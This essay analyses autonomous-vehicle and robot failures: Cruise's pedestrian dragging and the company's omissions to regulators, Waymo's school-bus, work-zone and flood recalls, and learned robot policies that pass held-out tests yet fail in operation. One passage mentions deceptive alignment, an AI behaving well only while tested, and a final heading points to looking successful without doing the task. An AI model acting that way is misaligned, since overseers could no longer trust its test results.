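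This scale works well after a sensor fault on an otherwise clear road. After a collision, however, a car may be able to drive well and still be unable to move safely. Pulling over depends on the extra assumption that nobody is under the car, caught on it, or lying in its path. That assumption usually holds after two cars scrape each other, but it did not hold in San Francisco. The dragging was also a coherent-logic failure in that the software followed its own logic in carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer.

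### A perception error or an unsafe rule

Exponent identifies the car's misclassification of the crash as a side collision as the root cause of its second movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. On this reading, the rule for pulling over was sound but received a false input. Cruise's cars already had a rule for staying put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, which would have prevented the dragging.

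The rarity of the circumstances gives this reading some support. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the subsystem could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". But Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles. If such collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in that distance is about 39 percent at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and 5 percent at one per 100 million. One accident is not enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

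Koopman puts more of the blame on the rule. He argues that the car had recent information that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her, so it should have needed at least permission from remote staff before moving again. It waited about a twentieth of a second. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* lists waiting for remote confirmation and keeping a safety driver in the car among the ways Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely.

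Exponent's own findings strengthen this argument. The software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person, so it had classed the impact as a collision with a vulnerable road user when it moved the car. Even if the impact had been at the side, the person could have been lying against a wheel. The rule also relied on lidar tracking at very close range, where the car's body can block the view. The estimate of the person's position was therefore probably least reliable when she was in the most danger.

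The strongest evidence against the rule is Exponent's comparison with a human driver. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have realized there had been some sort of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The driver could not have seen under the car either, but not knowing what was there would have been a reason to stay still. Cruise's software could move without first confirming that the space was clear.

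A stricter rule that kept the car in place after any collision with a person would have drawbacks. The software grouped unclassified objects with people, so the car might block a lane after hitting a plastic bin, and another vehicle could hit it from behind while it waited. Remote staff could shorten many of these delays, since they connected to this car within seconds, but the connection might fail or the queue might be long. These drawbacks could justify moving the car once someone had checked the scene, but not before anyone had a chance to look. The rule the car followed therefore seems unsafe, even though a perception error triggered it.

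Cruise updated the collision subsystem in the 950 copies of its driverless software covered by the recall, starting with its supervised test cars. The company said that the new version "would have remained stationary" on 2 October, but not whether the software now located pedestrians more accurately or required the car to stay still when their position was uncertain. Locating pedestrians more accurately would have prevented a repeat of this error, while requiring the car to stay still would also have protected people from other errors about where they were.

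The recall was also narrower than NHTSA's original concern, because it covered only what a car did after a collision. The agency had opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's incomplete disclosure was a separate, human failure. At 3:45 the next morning, an employee told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its briefings to NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It also omitted the dragging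 from its first two written reports to NHTSA, although it had sent the agency the full video on 3 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed the disclosure failure on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. The disclosure failure did not cause the woman's injuries, but it made it harder for officials to judge the risk from the rest of the fleet, which Vogt and the chief operating officer had decided on 3 October not to ground.

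On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's omission. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet in all its markets. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the California Public Utilities Commission's case over the company's disclosures. General Motors later ended the robotaxi business.

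## Why Waymo cars drove past school buses and into freeway work zones

The rule that set the Cruise car moving again applied only after a collision, but Waymo's cars had a comparable problem in ordinary traffic. From September 2025, some of them stopped for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove on before the bus had finished. In April and May 2026, others drove into freeway sections that construction crews had closed. Waymo attributed the first bus events, and possibly some of the freeway ones, to how its software ranked competing goals.

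American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Texas, where most of the documented bus events happened, requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped. A child walking around the front of the bus may be hidden from a driver until she steps into the next lane, so a driver can't rely on the road looking clear.

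### An old feature and a new prediction method

Waymo explained the bus events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a standard form that manufacturers fill out and NHTSA publishes. The recall covered 3,067 of its fifth-generation automated driving systems.

The software already had features to keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. A robotaxi that blocks a city bus, for example, delays everyone on board. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version of the software that used a different method to predict what other road users intended to do, and it deployed that version broadly in mid-September. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way.

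Waymo did not assign these events to the four stages of a driving system, but they fit them roughly as follows:

1. Perception detects the bus and its signals, and the planner begins to stop the car.
2. Prediction estimates what the bus and the vehicles around it are about to do. With the new method, the estimate sometimes implies that the car is blocking one of them.
3. The feature for priority vehicles turns this estimate into a reason to move.
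4. The planner now has two incompatible aims, staying put for the signals and getting out of the way. It ranks getting out of the way first.
5. Control drives the car past the bus while the stop arm is still out.

The behaviour required both the old feature and the new prediction method. Waymo said that the feature had been in the software earlier and that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Without the feature, a car would have had no reason to act on the new method's estimate. The ranking in the fourth step may also have been there all along, harmless as long as the two aims did not conflict at a school bus.

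This resembles the feature interaction problem that telephone engineers faced in the 1990s, except that Waymo had changed an input to an existing feature instead of adding a new feature. A reviewer who checked the August release for new rules about buses might have found none.

Waymo did not disclose what the new prediction method predicted about the buses, so the method may have been defective, which would make this a component failure. But a correct prediction could also have led to the same behaviour. A school bus at the kerb will pull away soon, and a car may really be standing where the bus or a vehicle behind it needs to go. The fix also suggests that the ranking mattered more than the prediction. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritized moving out of the way over remaining stationary for a bus with its signals on. The company described no repair to the prediction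 method, although it said the update contained other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses.

The view that such failures are just bad specifications is stronger here than it was for the honking cars, because the Texas traffic code already required cars to stay stopped for a school bus, while nobody had written down that robotaxis should be quiet in their own parking lot. Waymo's software evidently contained some version of this duty, since the cars did stop, but it didn't guarantee that no other aim could override it. To guarantee that, engineers have to check the duty against every other rule that might make a stopped car move, and check again whenever they change the information those rules use.

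### From the first event to the recall

Most of the dates below come from Waymo's report. The date of the federal investigation comes from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), and the date of the later Austin event comes from a Reuters article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
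| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the stop arm is back in |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that the company links to the behaviour |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identify the behaviour and write a software change |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
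| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the change as a hotfix, ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in all affected cars |
| 1 December | According to the Austin school district, a Waymo car is involved in another incident with a bus that is loading children |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

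Waymo had already installed the remedy when it decided on a recall. The recall put the defect on the public record but did not change the cars again.

Forty-four days passed between the first known event and the first installation of the hotfix. The Austin school district cited 19 documented incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but would not suspend service, because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district told Reuters that the event on 1 December showed the changes had not solved the problem.

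The 12 citations undercount the incidents. Schools in Atlanta recorded six in addition to the 19 in Austin, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Some incidents may not have led to a citation, and Waymo may have attributed others to a different cause.

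The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the behaviour reflects badly on Waymo whether it was old or new. If it was old, Waymo either did not know about it or did not act until the public complained. If it was new, Waymo's validation missed it, and the company's earlier safe miles were driven by different software. Waymo's report suggests it was new, because it began with one release. A good record before August 2025 was therefore poor evidence of how the cars would behave around school buses in September.

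### The wrong answer in Austin

Education Week (2026) reported that the NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026 into the school bus events in Austin, where the school district had by then documented 23. The clearest account of a single event is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the agency may still revise.

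At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. In clear daylight, the bus flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. The road had no central divider, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

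The outcome was the same as in the autumn, but the NTSB describes a different chain of decisions and does not mention any estimate that the car was in the bus's way. The car stopped correctly, and whether it should stay stopped then depended on whether the bus's stop signals were on. Waymo's hotfix had prioritized staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over clearing the way, but that priority did not apply once the system was treating the signals as off.

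After the Cruise dragging, Koopman argued that the car should have needed at least permission from remote staff before it moved again. In Austin, the Waymo car waited for a remote answer, and the answer was wrong. The Austin error shows that a remote check is another component that can fail, but it doesn't refute Koopman's argument, since someone who had watched the Cruise video would probably have kept that car still. Remote staff can also receive more questions than they can answer, as they did during the San Francisco blackout.

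The NTSB has reported the human agent's answer but has not determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, how long the agent had to look, or what Waymo's procedures required. The agent did make a mistake that a different agent might have avoided, so this is closer to a component failure than the events of the previous autumn were.

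Still, Waymo had designed a system in which a single wrong answer could send the car past the bus. A system could require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", such as a second opinion or agreement with its own cameras. This is because a wrong "No" puts children at risk, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps an empty car waiting a little longer.

The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, and the other five had human drivers. It still matters that a robotaxi stays stopped, because drivers behind it may follow if it moves. The car behind the Waymo moved only after the Waymo did, although the NTSB does not say that one caused the other.

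### Incidents after the remedy

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether that remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

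Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, so Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after an update that the company had described as sufficient. The incidents could still have become less frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is not public and that the query is not a finding against Waymo.

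This has at least two possible explanations. The chain from the autumn of 2025 may still have occurred in some situations after the hotfix, or the hotfix may have stopped it while other chains led to the same result, as the answer from Michigan did. The difference matters for judging the remedy because Waymo repaired a mechanism it had identified, whereas parents and regulators wanted it to eliminate a behaviour, which can have many mechanisms.

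Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation depends on someone recording the car and the police acting on it. Koopman notes that Austin has automatic enforcement cameras on its buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a robotaxi pass. The first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo could provide better evidence by using its sensor data to count bus encounters and the times a car failed to stay stopped.

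### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Its amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 cases of cars entering such zones. The first was in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more happened there on 19 April. In these six cases, the cars did not recognize signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into planned construction zones.

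Waymo restricted freeway driving while it introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered the work area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It said that in these seven cases the software may have wrongly ranked avoiding "other freeway hazards" above staying out of the work area, failed to recognize the work area, or both.

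The 13 entries took place on only three days. The cars share software and can repeat a mistake until somebody intervenes, so the entries should not be counted as 13 independent errors.

Waymo did not identify the "other freeway hazards" or say how many of the seven entries involved each cause. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone in May. He remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car "sped up". The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. Slade's account does not show what the software had recognized.

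### How a priority rule can choose the closed lane

The phrase "and/or" may reflect difficulty in separating the two causes. Waymo has not published how its planner ranks hazards, but many planners give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, where the planner gives some other hazard a penalty H, or move through the cones. Let W be the penalty for driving in a closed lane and p the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. The expected penalty for moving is then p × W, and the car enters the coned lane whenever p × W is less than H.

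A car's software might assign a penalty of 10 to staying in a lane with a hazard and 40 to entering a closed lane, with the second penalty multiplied by the estimated probability that the lane is closed. If the software is 90 percent sure of the closure, moving over carries a penalty of 36, so the car stays where it is. If poor recognition lowers the estimate to 20 percent, the penalty falls to 8 and the car drives through the cones. The car would also enter with the estimate at 90 percent if engineers had set the closed-lane penalty at only 10, because moving over would then carry a penalty of 9. The first entry comes from poor recognition and the second from a penalty set too low, but they would look identical on video. Moderate errors in both could also cause an entry that neither would have caused alone.

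Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them "more appropriately" against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This addresses a separate part of the problem, because swerving to avoid a hazard could explain why a car crossed a line of cones, but not why it kept driving at speed on the other side.

A simpler solution would be a strict ranking, in which the highest rule that applies always overrides the aims below it. This works for a school bus, because a car that has already stopped is seldom in much danger if it stays there. On a freeway, however, a strict rule against entering closed lanes could keep the car in front of a skidding lorry even when the closed lane beside it is empty. A rule to stop at any sign of roadworks could leave the car standing in fast traffic because of one stray cone.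 The right choice depends on how severe each hazard is and how uncertain the software's estimate of it is, so engineers cannot settle it with a fixed ranking.

The freeway entries are weaker evidence of a coherent-logic failure than the first bus events, where Waymo described in some detail how one aim overrode another. In seven of the 13 freeway entries, Waymo acknowledged wrongly ranked aims as one of two possible causes. In the other six, it described only a recognition failure.

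### Flooded lanes

Waymo's filing for a third recall gives too little information to group it with the other two. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 systems that could respond this way on higher-speed roads.

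The car did not stop despite the detection, so something between perception and control failed to produce the required response. Waymo did not explain what that was. The filing mentions no competing aim, mistaken prediction or ranking of hazards, so there is no basis for calling the event a priority-rule failure.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. This first remedy did not change how the cars responded to water, so it worked only as well as Waymo could predict where flooding would occur. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. CBS News reports that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

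### California's freeway ban

Waymo began to update its cars for construction zones on 16 June 2026 and started returning them to freeways on 25 June. The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280.

The patrol vehicles were carrying out a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*). The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

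On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The DMV said the November incidents happened even though Waymo had taken corrective action after those in May. It will lift the restriction only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

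Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in all its markets, including the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. One concerns closed freeway lanes and, according to Rivers, appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. This recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the ban. Waymo had no final remedy for the defect at the end of November and is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

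The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If both descriptions are accurate, the car may have dropped the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. That would resemble the Tempe crash, in which the software discarded its earlier measurements of the pedestrian. Waymo completed an update for this defect on 6 November.

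Hogan argues that events like the traffic break are hard for robotaxis because driving is partly social. Officers improvise, other drivers work out what the officers want, and no list of traffic rules covers every case. This is persuasive for a row of zigzagging patrol cars but less so for the construction zones, because cones and closure signs are standard ways to mark where not to drive, and Waymo had worked on recognizing them since at least April.

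The summer remedy may also have been too narrow to cover the traffic break on Interstate 280. It improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but reports of the incident do not mention a construction zone around the car. If there was none, the improvement would not have applied. The hotfix for school buses had a similar gap, because it did not apply once a remote agent had answered "No".

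### What Waymo's replies leave open

Waymo reported no collisions in the bus events covered by its recall, and no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events of October and November. Nobody has contradicted this. The known events therefore did no physical harm, but that is weak evidence that they were safe. Waymo's recall report for the school buses mentions 13 events, of which 12 led to citations and one, in September, did not. Even if the chance of hitting someone were one in five each time, 13 events would pass without a collision about 5 percent of the time. The actual risk is probably far lower, but 13 events are too few to prove it.

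The company also pointed out that a car's sensors and software for avoiding people kept working fully while it passed a bus. This is a better argument, because a car that wrongly drives on can still brake for a child it detects. But the sensors cannot see through the bus, so the legal duty to wait protects children when detection is least reliable. A child who steps out from in front of the bus may leave the car too little distance to stop.

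Waymo's broadest reply is to cite its overall safety record. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when the company announced the school bus recall, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. By November 2026, it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes. Even if these company figures are exactly right, they describe an average over all driving, in which school buses and closed lanes are rare.

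A robotaxi can crash far less often than human drivers overall and still be much more dangerous around school buses. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand serious crashes by human drivers happens around a stopped school bus. A robotaxi that had ten times as many of these crashes as humans, and 95 percent fewer everywhere else, would still have about 94 percent fewer serious crashes overall. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's cars have broken school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though this figure is for violations rather than crashes.

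A reader who commented on Koopman's post asked whether cars that are worse in a few rare situations are worth accepting if they prevent many deaths overall. The answer could well be yes if those were the only options, but Waymo did not have to choose between running its whole service and running none of it. Koopman suggests that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours, or used bus-tracking apps to avoid buses. Waymo did restrict one kind of driving in November, when it suspended freeway rides but continued the rest of its service, which it put at more than half a million trips a week.

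Independent evidence about the causes is still scarce. Waymo wrote the explanations in the recall reports, and although NHTSA published them, that does not mean it has confirmed them. Waymo left the form's separate field for describing the cause blank in the reports on school buses, construction zones and flooding, so what is known about the causes comes from its descriptions of the defects and remedies. The DMV has described what the cars did on the freeways but not why their software did it. NHTSA may test Waymo's explanation of the bus events in its recall query, and the NTSB may do so in its final report, which Koopman expected 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

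## How learned movement policies follow rules nobody intended

Engineers can read and reorder a hand-written list of priorities, but a learned policy contains no such list. They provide examples or rewards, and training adjusts the policy until it scores well on them. Sometimes the policy scores well by following a rule the engineers didn't intend, and they find out only when they see the robot move or fail to move.

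### Imitation and its loss

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records what the sensors measured and what the demonstrator did at each step. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the sensor readings. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the goal of training as

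θ* = arg min Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what the car sensed at moment i, cᵢ is a navigation command such as "take the next right", and aᵢ is what the demonstrator did. The loss ℓ measures how far the action of the policy π is from the demonstrator's, and training adjusts the policy's numbers θ to make the total loss as small as possible.

Developers then measure the loss on held-out data, recordings they kept out of training. A low loss shows that the policy has not just memorised its examples. But the demonstrator's earlier actions produced every situation in those recordings, so the test doesn't measure how the policy handles situations produced by its own earlier actions when it controls the robot in a closed loop.

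### A robot that could not start moving

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a LessWrong post, describes a policy that passed its held-out test but failed when it controlled the robot. The author, a master's student at the University of Toronto, spent six weeks training a humanoid with a research lead for Stanford's BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a competition in simulated household chores. They used a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their model also received the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, which roboticists call proprioception.

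The held-out loss looked excellent, but when the team ran the policy, the robot jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently. The author attributes this to the policy relying too heavily on the joint state. An arm that is moving forward usually keeps moving forward, so a policy can predict most actions well by continuing the arm's current motion. A robot at rest has no motion to continue, and the author concludes that the model never learned to start moving.

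To fix this, the team hid the joint state from the model during part of its training, at a rate that started at 60 percent and declined on a schedule. Whenever the joint state was missing, the model had to predict the action from the camera images.

This is one practitioner's report, and it includes no separate measurement of the fix's effect. The team also stopped replanning at every step and averaging the model's recent predictions. Instead, the robot carried out 50 actions before replanning, and success on navigation tasks rose from about 30 percent to 100 percent. Averaging contradictory plans could also make a robot jitter, so the joint state may not have been the only cause. The team's final score in the challenge was 1.78 percent.

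The paper compares the failure to deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI system might behave well only while people are testing it, but adds that this model did not intend to fool anyone. Put more plainly, the test measured something other than what the team needed to know.

### Why copying can score 98 percent

Suppose a demonstrator chooses either "stay" or "move" at each of 1,000 steps, and the choice changes at 20 of them. A policy that always repeats the demonstrator's previous action is wrong only at those 20 steps, so its accuracy is 98 percent.

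When the policy controls a robot that starts at rest, the previous action is "stay", so the policy chooses "stay", which becomes the previous action for the next step. The robot never moves. The held-out test didn't reveal this because the recording supplied the demonstrator's previous action at every step. Each time the demonstrator started moving after a pause, the test counted only one error, because from the next step the policy could copy the demonstrator's "move".

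A policy that uses the camera but chooses the wrong action at a random 5 percent of steps is only 95 percent accurate, so a developer who goes by the held-out score would choose the copying policy instead. But the camera policy would nearly always set off within a step or two of the right moment, and most of its mistakes would cause a brief stutter.

Scoring only the 20 steps where the action changes would expose the copying policy, which would get all of them wrong, while the camera policy would get about 19 right. This check is easy to run, but it still uses situations that the demonstrator created, so it can't show what happens after the policy's own mistakes have taken the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went.

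### Earlier versions of the problem

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar failure in simulated cars in 2019 and called it the inertia problem. In the training data, a car stopped at a red light was almost always still stopped a moment later. Their policy received the car's speed as an input and learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so some cars stopped and did not start again.

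The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and measured the share of trips that failed because the car sat still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. That share rose with the amount of training data. The extra hours contained the same correlation between being stopped and staying stopped, so they did not correct it. In most conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours drove best.

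To partly fix this, the researchers also trained the part of the network that processes images to predict the car's speed, which encouraged it to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

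*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the more general problem. A policy suffers from causal confusion when it relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. In the paper's example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and a policy trained on images that include the light may learn to brake only when the light is on. A policy trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

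"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tests whether extra information can make an imitation-trained policy worse by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out data but scored worse when it played. The paper also cites driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving in the game, it had about twice as many collisions and needed more than twice as many interventions.

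In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied policies that repeat the previous action, the case on which the calculation above is based. They expect this behavior when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover the past action from its inputs. They trained policies for six simulated robots on pairs of consecutive observations, then measured how well a separate model could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were more predictable than the demonstrators for all six robots. For a one-legged hopper, the imitator's prediction error was about one-eighth of the demonstrator's.

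One simulated walker fell because its right knee kept repeating an extended position when it should have bent. Some copies of another robot, the Half-Cheetah, never started moving. These failures are the closest published parallel to the one in the LessWrong post. The robot in that post also met both conditions, since joint velocities reveal most of the last action. The parallel makes the post's diagnosis more plausible but does not confirm it.

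### What joint state does in newer models

Recent vision-language-action models learn from far more data, but they can still depend on joint state in the same way. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted π0, a widely used model, to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. All the demonstrations used a table 80 cm high. The researchers then tested the robot at that height and two others, with 30 trials at each height.

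| Joint state during training and use | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Included, then shifted by hand to match the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Included, with random noise of up to 5 cm in the height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Left out, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative. The researchers changed only the reported height of the arm, and successes rose from 0 to 30 out of 30 trials, so the failure came from how the policy used that number. It had tied its movements to the heights at which the demonstrators' arms had moved. The policy failed every trial in the first row partly because its training data contained no other table heights.

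In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that policies with cameras and joint state did 15.8 percent worse than policies with cameras alone. In an assembly task, they let a camera-only policy control the arm, then switched to the policy that also used joint state for ten steps. The switch made little difference in the middle of a steady movement, but success fell noticeably when the robot had to locate its target or change its motion. These moments correspond to the 20 changes in the worked example.

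Lu and colleagues attribute this to training. Joint state is a short list of numbers that tracks the motion directly, while the visual difference between a half-closed and a closed gripper, for example, may be a few pixels. Training reduces the loss faster when the network uses the numbers, so the visual part of the network learns less. They found the same pattern in Octo, a vision-language-action model. Adding joint state lowered its success rate in all four tasks they tried, from 95 to 82 percent in one.

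Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the model π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks, varying only whether and how joint state entered the model. The average success rate was 54.6 percent without joint state and between 55.7 and 57.7 percent with it. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

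On longer tasks, one version improved from 28.2 to 39.0 percent when it received the last eight readings of the robot's state instead of one. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 30.8 percent, so most of the benefit came from the history. This complicates any simple reading of the copycat research, because a short history lets a policy recover its last action. Very long histories, of up to 96 readings, lowered performance, especially in tasks that required precision. Most of these results come from a single training run in simulation.

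How the joint state enters the model also matters. *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) found that it helped only when converted into tokens from the language model's own vocabulary. Feeding it in through a small separate network made results worse. Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured a slight gain from feeding it in a similar way, but the gain could have been chance, and their best single-reading result also came from text tokens.

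Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Zhao, Chen and colleagues evaluated their longer tasks under conditions like those in training, where a remembered trajectory often still works, while Zhao, Lu and colleagues moved the table. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lu, Xia and colleagues found harm even when objects stayed within their usual range of positions.

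### A balance policy on a suspended robot

A policy can also fail because someone switches it on in a physical situation where its rule can't work. A video that spread online in 2025 showed a Unitree H1, a humanoid about as tall as an adult, thrashing its limbs while it hung from a crane. Its handlers said a balancing policy was running while the robot's feet were off the ground.

The video shows the robot thrashing while suspended, but not which software was running, what the sensors measured or what commands the motors received. The handlers' account is credible because they were in a position to know what they had started, but a faulty sensor or a wrong command could look much the same on video. Anyone with the policy and the robot's logs could test the explanation by simulating an H1 hanging from a rope and comparing its movements with the real robot's.

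The mechanism they described is physically plausible. A balance policy measures the body's tilt and moves the legs to reduce it. This works on the ground because the floor pushes back. If each correction halves the tilt, a tilt of 4 degrees becomes 2, then 1. On a rope, the same leg movement swings the body instead. If each correction sends the body one and a half times as far the other way, 4 degrees becomes 6, then 9, then 13.5, until the motors reach their limits.

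These figures are invented, and a suspended robot would not necessarily behave this way. If the rope held the body at a fixed tilt, the policy might keep one leg stiffly extended. The robot thrashes only if its own corrections keep producing new errors.

According to the handlers' account, this failure came from consistent internal logic, since the policy did on the rope what it would have done on the floor. A person was also one of the interacting components, because somebody had to start the policy or leave it running. A check that the feet were carrying weight before the policy could start would have prevented the failure.

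### Looking successful without doing the task

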